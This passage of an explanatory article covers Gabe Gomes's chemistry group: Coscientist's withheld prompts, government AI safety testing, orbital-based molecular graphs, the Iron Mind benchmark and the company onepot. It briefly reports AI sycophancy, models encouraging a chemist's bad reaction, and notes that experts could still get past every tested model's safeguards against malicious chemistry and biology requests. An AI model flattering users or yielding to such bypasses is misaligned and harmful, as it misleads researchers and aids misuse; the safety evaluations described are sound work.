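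Because an agent's behaviour depends on the exact wording of its instructions, withholding the prompts prevents outsiders from properly repeating the experiments or finding out which parts of the design mattered. The reviewers' access helps a little, since people outside the group did try the system, but readers have to take their word for it. Carnegie Mellon's announcement nevertheless described the work as "fully traceable and reproducible", as Duffy put it, on the grounds that Coscientist documents every step. Such a log lets its owners retrace an experiment but doesn't let another laboratory run the same system.

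Boiko and colleagues answered instead that others could reproduce the outcomes with the open frameworks for building agents that programmers were already developing. This undercuts the case for secrecy. If chemists can rebuild Coscientist from public parts, so can people with worse intentions, and if chemists can't, the results are hard to check. The best defence of secrecy is probably that a finished tool saves time and effort even for people who could build their own, and in spring 2023 the team had to make most of the components itself. That defence was already weaker by December, and it has weakened further as general-purpose models have improved.

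The condition for release was never very clear either. When Labenz asked on the podcast what would satisfy him, Gomes said he did not know how to answer in a way he would be comfortable with. He called President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI a very good path forward, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that governments still largely lacked systems for reviewing AI risks like the ones they have for new drugs or cars.

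The full code does not appear to be public. Gomes told Labenz that a version was public on GitHub, but that the parts that worried him most were not available anywhere. Scripps AI Enablement's directory entry, *Coscientist (CMU)*, lists the code as available on request and cites the paper's supplement. The entry is second-hand and doesn't match the condition in the paper, so it is weak evidence that the policy has changed.

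### Advising governments and testing models

On the podcast, Gomes disagreed both with people who dismissed the dangers and with people who expected doomsday. He was not worried, at least for now, about runaway self-improving AI, and worried much more about the misuse of things already available. He opposed holding back the development of language models and had "no question" that the technology would help to contain its own dangers. In his view, tools are neither good nor bad, and the user's intent is what counts. This is hard to reconcile with the preprint's appeal for guardrails, which developers build into a tool before anyone knows the user's intent.

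He preferred to compare the field with gain-of-function research, in which biologists give an organism new abilities, sometimes to learn how dangerous it could become. He acknowledged that such research is controversial but said it can help people understand what is possible. He did not propose it as a model. He also said that he was not a policy person and that his role was to give the specialists clear information.

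Stoughton names Gomes as one of several researchers who advised the US government on the safe use of AI, in efforts such as the 2023 executive order. According to his Carnegie Mellon University profile page, *Gabe Gomes*, he advised the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in 2023–2024 and the UK AI Safety Institute, both ad hoc, which suggests occasional advice rather than a staff position. Public accounts don't give enough detail to tell whether he changed anything in either place.

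The UK's AI Security Institute, which took its present name in February 2025, does the kind of work Gomes had been asking for. On the podcast, he praised it for trying to make safety more formal. Its *Fourth progress report* describes an early exercise in April 2024 that included chemistry and biology tests of publicly available models.

Gomes also co-founded eνals, a consultancy that evaluates AI models for scientific use. In *Team Provides a Roadmap for Large Language Models in Chemical Research* (Smith, 2025), he and MacKnight criticised existing tests for often checking only whether a model can retrieve facts. They wanted tasks based on information that appeared after the model's training, so that it could not have memorised the answers. For models with tools, they would check whether the model picks the right ones in a sensible order and adapts when one fails. They also wanted experts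 to judge the results alongside automatic scoring.

These are sensible proposals, and the first would have fixed a weakness in Coscientist's yield game, which used old public data. Gomes now has a commercial interest in the view that current evaluations are inadequate, but many people with no such interest agree with him. For instance, researchers in bioterrorism and health intelligence wrote in ZME Science's *Chatbots won't help anyone make weapons of mass destruction* that there was no consistent, widely followed way to assess the risk from a model.

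The most detailed public results come from the AI Security Institute, which had tested more than 30 leading systems by late 2025. The institute wrote over 280 open-ended questions in chemistry and a similar set in biology. People with doctorates or comparable experience scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. The best models beat the biology score by about 60% and were catching up quickly in chemistry. In late 2024, the institute first saw models that could write feasible laboratory protocols, and it checked some of the protocols in a real laboratory. Those were biology tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about chemical weapons.

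The guardrails that Gomes had asked for improved over the same period. For some types of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as for a model released six months earlier. Yet the institute found weaknesses in every system it tested. Openly available models were also only four to eight months behind the best closed ones, and a developer has much less control over how people use a model once they can download it.

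None of this settles how much language models add to the chemical threat in particular. In *Author Interview*, Bajema (2024) spoke to Ryan Stendall, a chemist and AI safety researcher who thinks these models could lower the barriers to developing and using chemical weapons. The models' high scores on expert questions make his concern more plausible, but an attacker also needs materials and practical skill, which written tests don't measure.

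### Tools, not oracles

Gomes has warned about accidental harm at least as consistently as about deliberate misuse. In 2022 he warned on Bringing Chemistry to Life about ChatGPT's confident tone. In 2025 he and MacKnight told Smith that confident errors are worse in chemistry than in most fields, because a made-up procedure could lead someone to mix incompatible chemicals, and a small mistake in how a model represents a molecule can change the whole result. They recommended connecting models to databases, instruments and specialised software, so that answers depend less on what the models learned in training.

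In his March 2026 interview with Scientific American, Gomes raised a second problem, sycophancy, or a model's tendency to agree with its user. He blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training in which people judge a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. People often like to be told they are right, so the model can learn to do that. A chemist who suggests a bad reaction may then get encouragement and reasons why it should work. Gomes advised people to use models as tools, not oracles, and to "trust but verify".

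That is much the same remedy he had in 2022. Sycophancy, however, is harder to deal with than the made-up facts he first worried about. A database can supply a missing boiling point, but it is less likely to help when the user's question contains a mistake and the model answers without correcting it.

His optimism has not changed much either. He told Duffy in 2023 that the benefits of AI-enabled science "far outweigh the negatives", though he thought researchers had a responsibility to provide fail-safes. In a 2026 interview he was "incredibly optimistic" and discussed misuse in one sentence, saying it was up to society to minimise the downsides, whereas in 2023 he had named the companies that should act. The 2026 interview was short and edited, so it is not enough to show that he now worries less.

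Much of this optimism comes from the hope that AI will open science to people without specialist training. Gomes told Scientific American about a student who joined his group in 2024 with no programming background and, partly by learning from language models, came to handle the computational side of advanced projects. That student had experienced colleagues who could catch mistakes. A beginner working alone would find it much harder to verify anything, and Gomes said that sycophancy is a problem "if you don't know what you don't know". The same ease of use could help a person with bad intentions and little training, so his hopes for wider access are hard to separate from his fears about misuse.

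## The group's work since Coscientist, and where its members went

After Coscientist, Gomes's group also continued research without language models, returning to stereoelectronic effects, the subject of his doctorate. In *Advancing Molecular Machine Learning Representations with Stereoelectronics-Infused Molecular Graphs*, Boiko, Reschützegger and colleagues (2024) tried to give machine learning models the orbital information that organic chemists use to explain why molecules behave as they do. Thiago Reschützegger worked at the Federal University of Santa Maria in Brazil, and the senior authors were Gomes and Samuel Blau of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The journal version came out in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025.

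### Adding orbitals to a molecular graph

A molecular graph represents a molecule for a computer, with atoms as nodes and bonds as links. In the chlorinated ring that shows the anomeric effect, the axial and equatorial forms have the same atoms and the same bonds, so they have the same graph. A model given only the graph has to predict the same energy for both. The graph also leaves out the lone pair and the antibonding orbital that chemists usually use to explain why the axial form is more stable.

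The new graphs keep the atoms and add a node for every lone pair and every bond. Each bond node carries data on the bond's bonding and antibonding orbitals. For each case in which a filled orbital donates electrons to an empty one, the graph also records the energy gained, the strength of the interaction and the energy gap between the orbitals. These are the quantities in the formula from Gomes's 2018 review with Alabugin.

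The numbers come from natural bond orbital analysis, the method Gomes used in his doctorate. Chemists who think this method exaggerates donation will object to the graphs for the same reason. A network trained on the method's output learns to reproduce that output, so accurate predictions don't show how large donation really is.

### Replacing the calculation with two networks

The analysis first requires a quantum-mechanical calculation, which can take hours or days for a short piece of protein and is infeasible for a whole one. Boiko and colleagues therefore trained two graph neural networks to predict the result. In these networks, each node repeatedly gathers information from its neighbours.

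Software first turns the molecule's three-dimensional structure into an ordinary graph. The first network predicts how many lone pairs each atom has and their types, and the software uses these predictions to add the lone-pair and bond nodes. From this extended graph, the second network predicts the properties of every node, as well as which orbitals interact and how strongly.

Some atoms have lone pairs with quite different shapes that start out identical in the extended graph, so an ordinary network would give them identical properties. The oxygen in furan, a flat five-membered ring, has two such lone pairs. One solution was to have the first network label each lone pair by its shape. The other was to give the nodes random starting values and have the second network revise them in five rounds until they diverged. Labelling worked slightly better, but random values are more general because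 nobody has to choose labels in advance.

The team also used the model to help choose its training data. It started with calculations on 29,500 structures and trained three copies of the second network. It then ran calculations on the new molecules for which the copies' predictions differed most and added the results to the training data, in rounds of 20,000 to 30,000 structures. The first round added many boron compounds, which had been scarce in the original sample. Bayesian optimisation also uses a model's uncertainty to choose what to do next, but here the aim was to improve the model rather than a reaction.

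The first network's predictions gave the correct extended graph in 98% of cases. The second network, which predicts orbital interactions, reached an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.982. AUROC is the chance that the network scores a randomly chosen real interaction higher than a randomly chosen pair of orbitals that do not interact, so guessing gives 0.5. Suppose three real interactions score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two non-interacting pairs score 0.5 and 0.1. The real interaction scores higher in five of the six possible comparisons, for an AUROC of 0.83.

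An AUROC of 0.982 is very good, but a model with that score can still produce many false positives, because most pairs of orbitals in a large molecule don't interact. For example, it might find 93 of 100 real interactions but wrongly flag 7% of 9,900 other pairs, which is 693 false positives. A chemist who wants a reliable list of interactions therefore also needs to know the precision, the share of flagged pairs that are real. Boiko and colleagues plotted precision for molecules of different sizes and found no significant drop for the larger ones.

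### Better predictions, with a catch

The team next tested whether the extra information helps a model predict other properties. They trained the same type of network on different versions of the graph, using QM9, a standard collection of small molecules. Adding electronic data to the atoms improved the predictions, and so did adding the new nodes without the data. The full graph did better still, especially for the dipole moment, which measures how unevenly charge is spread over a molecule. Graphs from the two networks worked almost as well as graphs from the full calculation. This is probably the most useful result, because it avoids the computing time the full calculation needs.

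On QM7, a smaller dataset, the graphs predicted the gap between the highest filled and lowest empty orbitals better than all the other representations. They tied for first on the dipole moment and came a close second on two other properties. This comparison is less clean because the other representations were tested with a different learning algorithm, which may explain part of the difference.

However, Boiko and colleagues acknowledge that other networks, which work directly from the positions of the atoms in space, do substantially better on these tasks. Their own method also needs those positions to build the graph, so anybody who can use it could use one of the stronger networks instead. The orbital graphs might improve those networks too, but the team left that for later work. For now, the better argument for the graphs is that a chemist can see from them which lone pair is donating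 to which bond.

That argument is strongest for proteins, where the direct calculation is impossible. Orbital interactions are mostly local, so the team reasoned that a network trained on small molecules should also work on large ones. They tried it on a potassium channel, a protein that lets potassium ions through a cell membrane. Earlier calculations on parts of the channel had found oxygen lone pairs donating into neighbouring carbon–oxygen double bonds, and the network found these interactions in most of the expected places. To test the network more broadly, the team ran the full calculation on protein fragments near the limit of what was feasible. The network took seconds on each fragment and was about as accurate as it was on small molecules.

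The model was trained on few examples of atoms that are many bonds apart and more than 2.8 ångströms apart in space, so its predictions for those are less reliable. It also handles only neutral molecules without unpaired electrons, which limits its use for proteins, since many of them carry charges. The group was much more guarded with Coscientist, but it put this model's code online, along with a web application where chemists can try their own molecules.

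### Iron Mind

In Coscientist's yield game, GPT-4 had beaten Bayesian optimisation at choosing reaction conditions, but the optimiser was weak and the game used only two datasets. MacKnight, Regio and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger contest on the Iron Mind platform in *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers*. Jose Emilio Regio was in Carnegie Mellon's chemistry department, and two other co-authors were at the US Air Force Research Laboratory.

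As before, chemists had already measured the results for every combination, so the players looked them up in a table. Two of the six datasets record conversion (the share of the starting material that reacts), and the other four record yield.

| Reaction | What the player chooses | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Suzuki (conversion) | 8 aryl halides, 10 boron compounds, 12 sets of conditions | 960 |
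| Suzuki (yield) | 4 and 3 starting materials, 7 bases, 11 ligands, 4 solvents | 3,696 |
| Buchwald–Hartwig | 16 aryl halides, 3 bases, 4 ligands, 24 additives | 4,608 |
| Reductive amination (conversion) | 16 substrates, 3 and 4 amounts of two reagents, 2 solvents, 2 concentrations | 768 |
| Amide coupling | 3 acids, 3 amines, 72 sets of conditions | 648 |
| Chan–Lam | 10 sulfonamides, 2 boronic acids, 4 catalysts, 4 solvents, 6 bases | 1,920 |

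The players were 18 LLMs (six each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) and six versions of Bayesian optimisation. Each played every dataset 20 times, with 20 experiments per game. One game covered 0.4% of the Buchwald–Hartwig combinations, compared with 6.9% in the 2023 game. At each turn, the LLM received all the results so far and had to analyse them, form a hypothesis, give its reasoning and choose the next experiment. The score for a game was the best result the player found.

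A random player also took part. It typically reached about 100% on the Suzuki conversion dataset, which left better players little to gain and made that dataset nearly useless for comparing players. Good results were rarer in the other five datasets.

The best LLMs matched or beat Bayesian optimisation on all five datasets with a single goal. Their lead was clearest on Buchwald–Hartwig and reductive amination, where MacKnight and colleagues found a Cliff's delta above 0.5 for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Cliff's delta is the share of wins minus the share of losses when every game by one method is compared with every game by the other. Without ties, a value above 0.5 means winning more than three-quarters of the comparisons. Anthropic's models from Claude 3.7 Sonnet onwards were also very consistent from one game to the next.

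Bayesian optimisation did well on both Suzuki datasets, and on some datasets it beat many of the weaker LLMs. Its results depended on how the team described the ingredients. Computed descriptors, like those in kraken, helped on amide coupling but hurt on Buchwald–Hartwig and Suzuki yield, and a chemist has to decide whether to use them before seeing the results. Choosing an LLM is also hard, because neither model size nor release date reliably predicted the score.

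Some LLMs wasted turns by proposing experiments they had already run, despite instructions not to. The LLMs that often did this tended to settle early on mediocre conditions. Bayesian optimisation software cannot repeat an experiment because it removes each tested combination from the list. A similar check would be easy to add to an LLM.

The team also measured how widely each player spread its choices, using normalised Shannon entropy:

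entropy = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ n

Here n is the number of options for one ingredient, p is the share of turns in which the player picked a given option, and the sum runs over all the options. With four solvents, using each equally often gives 1, alternating between two gives 0.5 and sticking to one gives 0. LLMs generally had higher entropy than the optimisers. After the 2023 game, the Coscientist team suggested that the optimiser might be doing badly because it was still exploring. In Iron Mind the LLMs explored more and still often won, so that explanation doesn't account for the results there. But variety alone is not an advantage, since random choices are varied too.

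The goals for the sixth dataset, Chan–Lam, were to make more of the desired product and less of a by-product. Bayesian optimisation did better than the LLMs here, but that result depends on the scoring. Each combination had about three measurements, and the team scored it by the worst one. When scored by the average, some LLMs matched Bayesian optimisation, and when scored by the best measurement, several beat it. MacKnight and colleagues suspect that LLMs give too much weight to a single high result when repeated measurements differ.

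They recommend LLMs for well-studied reactions with many separate options and few good combinations. They prefer Bayesian optimisation for unfamiliar chemistry and for continuous settings such as temperature, and lean towards Bayesian optimisation for problems with several goals. The advice is sensible, but the benchmark had no continuous settings and only one dataset with two goals, so the evidence for parts of it is limited. LLMs also cost much more to run than an optimiser, though usually little compared with the experiments.

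### Chemical knowledge or remembered data?

All the data came from the literature, so the LLMs might have seen the answers during training. MacKnight and colleagues reply that the models also did well on amide coupling, whose dataset was recent and unlikely to have been in the training data. This is only weak evidence against memorisation, because the preprint behind the dataset seems to date from 2024 and the models tested included some released in 2025. Amide coupling is also one of the most studied reactions in medicinal chemistry, so a model could choose well without having seen this dataset.

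A second test is harder to interpret. The team gave the LLMs the full Chan–Lam paper before the game, and several improved a lot. The team treats the paper as useful background for an unfamiliar reaction, but it is about finding the best conditions for this same coupling, so the models may have found the answer in it.

The design of the game also favours textbook knowledge. In all six datasets, the player chooses at least one of the starting materials as well as the conditions. A player who knows which aryl halides usually react most easily can pick one and get a high yield. Chemists normally need a particular product, which fixes the starting materials, and have to find conditions that work for it. A fairer test would fix the product and use unpublished reactions. MacKnight and colleagues call for trials on reactions whose best conditions are still unknown, which would also deal with memorisation.

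Iron Mind's results are easy to check because the group published the record of every game. Anyone can also play on a website, without programming. MacKnight and colleagues hope that chemists will play and explain their choices, so that the group can compare human reasoning with the models'. The paper includes only sample games by people, so it does not show whether LLMs beat expert chemists.

### Active models and reaction kinetics

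Gomes, MacKnight and their co-authors made a broader case for LLMs in *Rethinking Chemical Research in the Age of Large Language Models*, published in Nature Computational Science in 2025. Computational and experimental chemists often work separately for months, and the team thinks LLMs could bring the two groups together. In an interview about the article, Gomes and MacKnight told Smith that this depends on using the models in an "active" environment. There, a model can search current papers, calculate a property with specialised software or run an experiment, and then use the result, rather than passively answering from its training.

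They see the most promise in using language models to read large amounts of literature, plan experiments and translate English into code for instruments. The researcher would become more of a director, defining the questions and interpreting the answers. They name trust as the main obstacle, followed by practical ones such as connecting models to existing laboratory equipment. Chemistry is also awkward for a model trained mostly on text, because chemists also work with spectra and molecular structures.

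Iron Mind complicates the argument a little. Its LLMs had no search engine or chemistry software and received only the results of their own experiments, so any advantage they had over the optimisers came largely from training, the source that Gomes and MacKnight consider least reliable. But a bad suggestion in the game used up just one turn. The results are compatible with the argument if the chemistry an LLM remembers from training is good enough to suggest an experiment but not to replace one.

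In a 2026 interview with Scientific American, Gomes said that his group had built one of the largest datasets of experimental reactions with kinetics, or measurements of how fast a reaction proceeds. Most datasets, including those in Iron Mind, give only the final result. Two reactions might both show a 60% yield after a day, for example, although one stopped within ten minutes because its catalyst broke down and the other was still going and needed more time. A sturdier catalyst would help the one that stopped. Chemists rarely collect kinetic data on a large scale because they have to sample each reaction repeatedly, which is tedious for people but well suited to robots. Gomes did not name a publication or give the number of reactions, so it is hard to judge how large the dataset is.

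### The group, its students and onepot

Gomes was still at Carnegie Mellon when that interview appeared in March 2026. An undated university profile also lists affiliations with the Machine Learning Department, the Scott Institute for Energy Innovation and the cloud laboratory. The group's stated aim has changed little since he arrived, except that it now includes AI agents that run experiments. The group belongs to three centres funded by the US National Science Foundation, which work on computer-assisted synthesis, synthesis that combines enzymes with ordinary chemistry, and reactions driven by light. It also belongs to the Catalysis Innovation Consortium.

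MacKnight was a doctoral student in chemical engineering at Carnegie Mellon in 2025. According to *Robert MacKnight*, a short profile from C-CAS, the centre for computer-assisted synthesis, he is interested in building quantum-mechanical information into Bayesian optimisation. This is close to the plan Gomes had in 2022, and it means the Iron Mind comparison came from someone working to improve the method that often lost. MacKnight also seems to have co-founded eνals, the consultancy that evaluates AI models, since he and Gomes told Smith that "we co-founded" it.

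Boiko, who trained as an organic chemist in Russia before joining Gomes for doctoral work, co-founded onepot, a company in South San Francisco that makes small molecules to order. The company announced $13 million in funding in November 2025. Its backers include Khosla Ventures and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, according to *The new infrastructure for molecular creation* by Norrsken VC, which is also an investor. After Coscientist, Gomes had said that he and Boiko were founding a company to sell a version of it. It is unclear whether onepot grew out of that plan, and Gomes is not an author of the company's main paper.

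That paper, *onepot CORE* (Tyrin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), describes a catalogue of 3.4 billion molecules that customers can order. Almost all exist only as entries in a file. The company takes chemicals that suppliers have in stock and lists every product it could make from them with seven common reactions, including amide, Suzuki and Buchwald–Hartwig couplings. As in kraken, the numbers grow quickly. For example, 60,000 amines and 50,000 acids would give 3 billion possible amides.

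Many of those reactions would fail, so a machine learning model removes the ones unlikely to work. The company's own experiments raised the model's accuracy on amide couplings from 55% to 77%. The test contained equal numbers of successes and failures, so 55% was barely better than chance. At 77% the model is useful, though it still gets nearly one in four test cases wrong.

An agent called Phil develops the laboratory procedures. For ureas, it designed experiments, ran them on the company's equipment, analysed the results and used them to refine the procedure. Coscientist had followed a similar cycle, but its two couplings only had to produce a detectable amount of the right compound, whereas Onepot has to deliver purified samples that a customer can test. Tyrin and colleagues checked 24 compounds by nuclear magnetic resonance, which gives much more detail about a molecule's structure than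 its mass does, and all 24 matched the expected structures. One sample that had looked completely pure in the routine analysis measured about 95% pure in this extra check.

The fastest order, for 30 compounds, took five business days, and the median delivery time in the United States is just under ten. Tyrin and colleagues say that competing catalogues often need four to five weeks for synthesis. By those figures, onepot is typically two or three times as fast. Norrsken says it was six to ten times as fast for early customers, perhaps compared with slower custom work. Much of the remaining delay has little to do with AI. In the first order, synthesis took a day or two and the rest of the time was spent waiting for suppliers, some of which onepot then dropped.

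Onepot has since begun working with companies that design drugs by computer. In June 2026 it announced a partnership with Receptor.AI (*Receptor.AI and onepot partner to shorten the path from virtual hits*, 2026). Receptor.AI's software will pick out promising molecules, and onepot will make them for laboratory tests.
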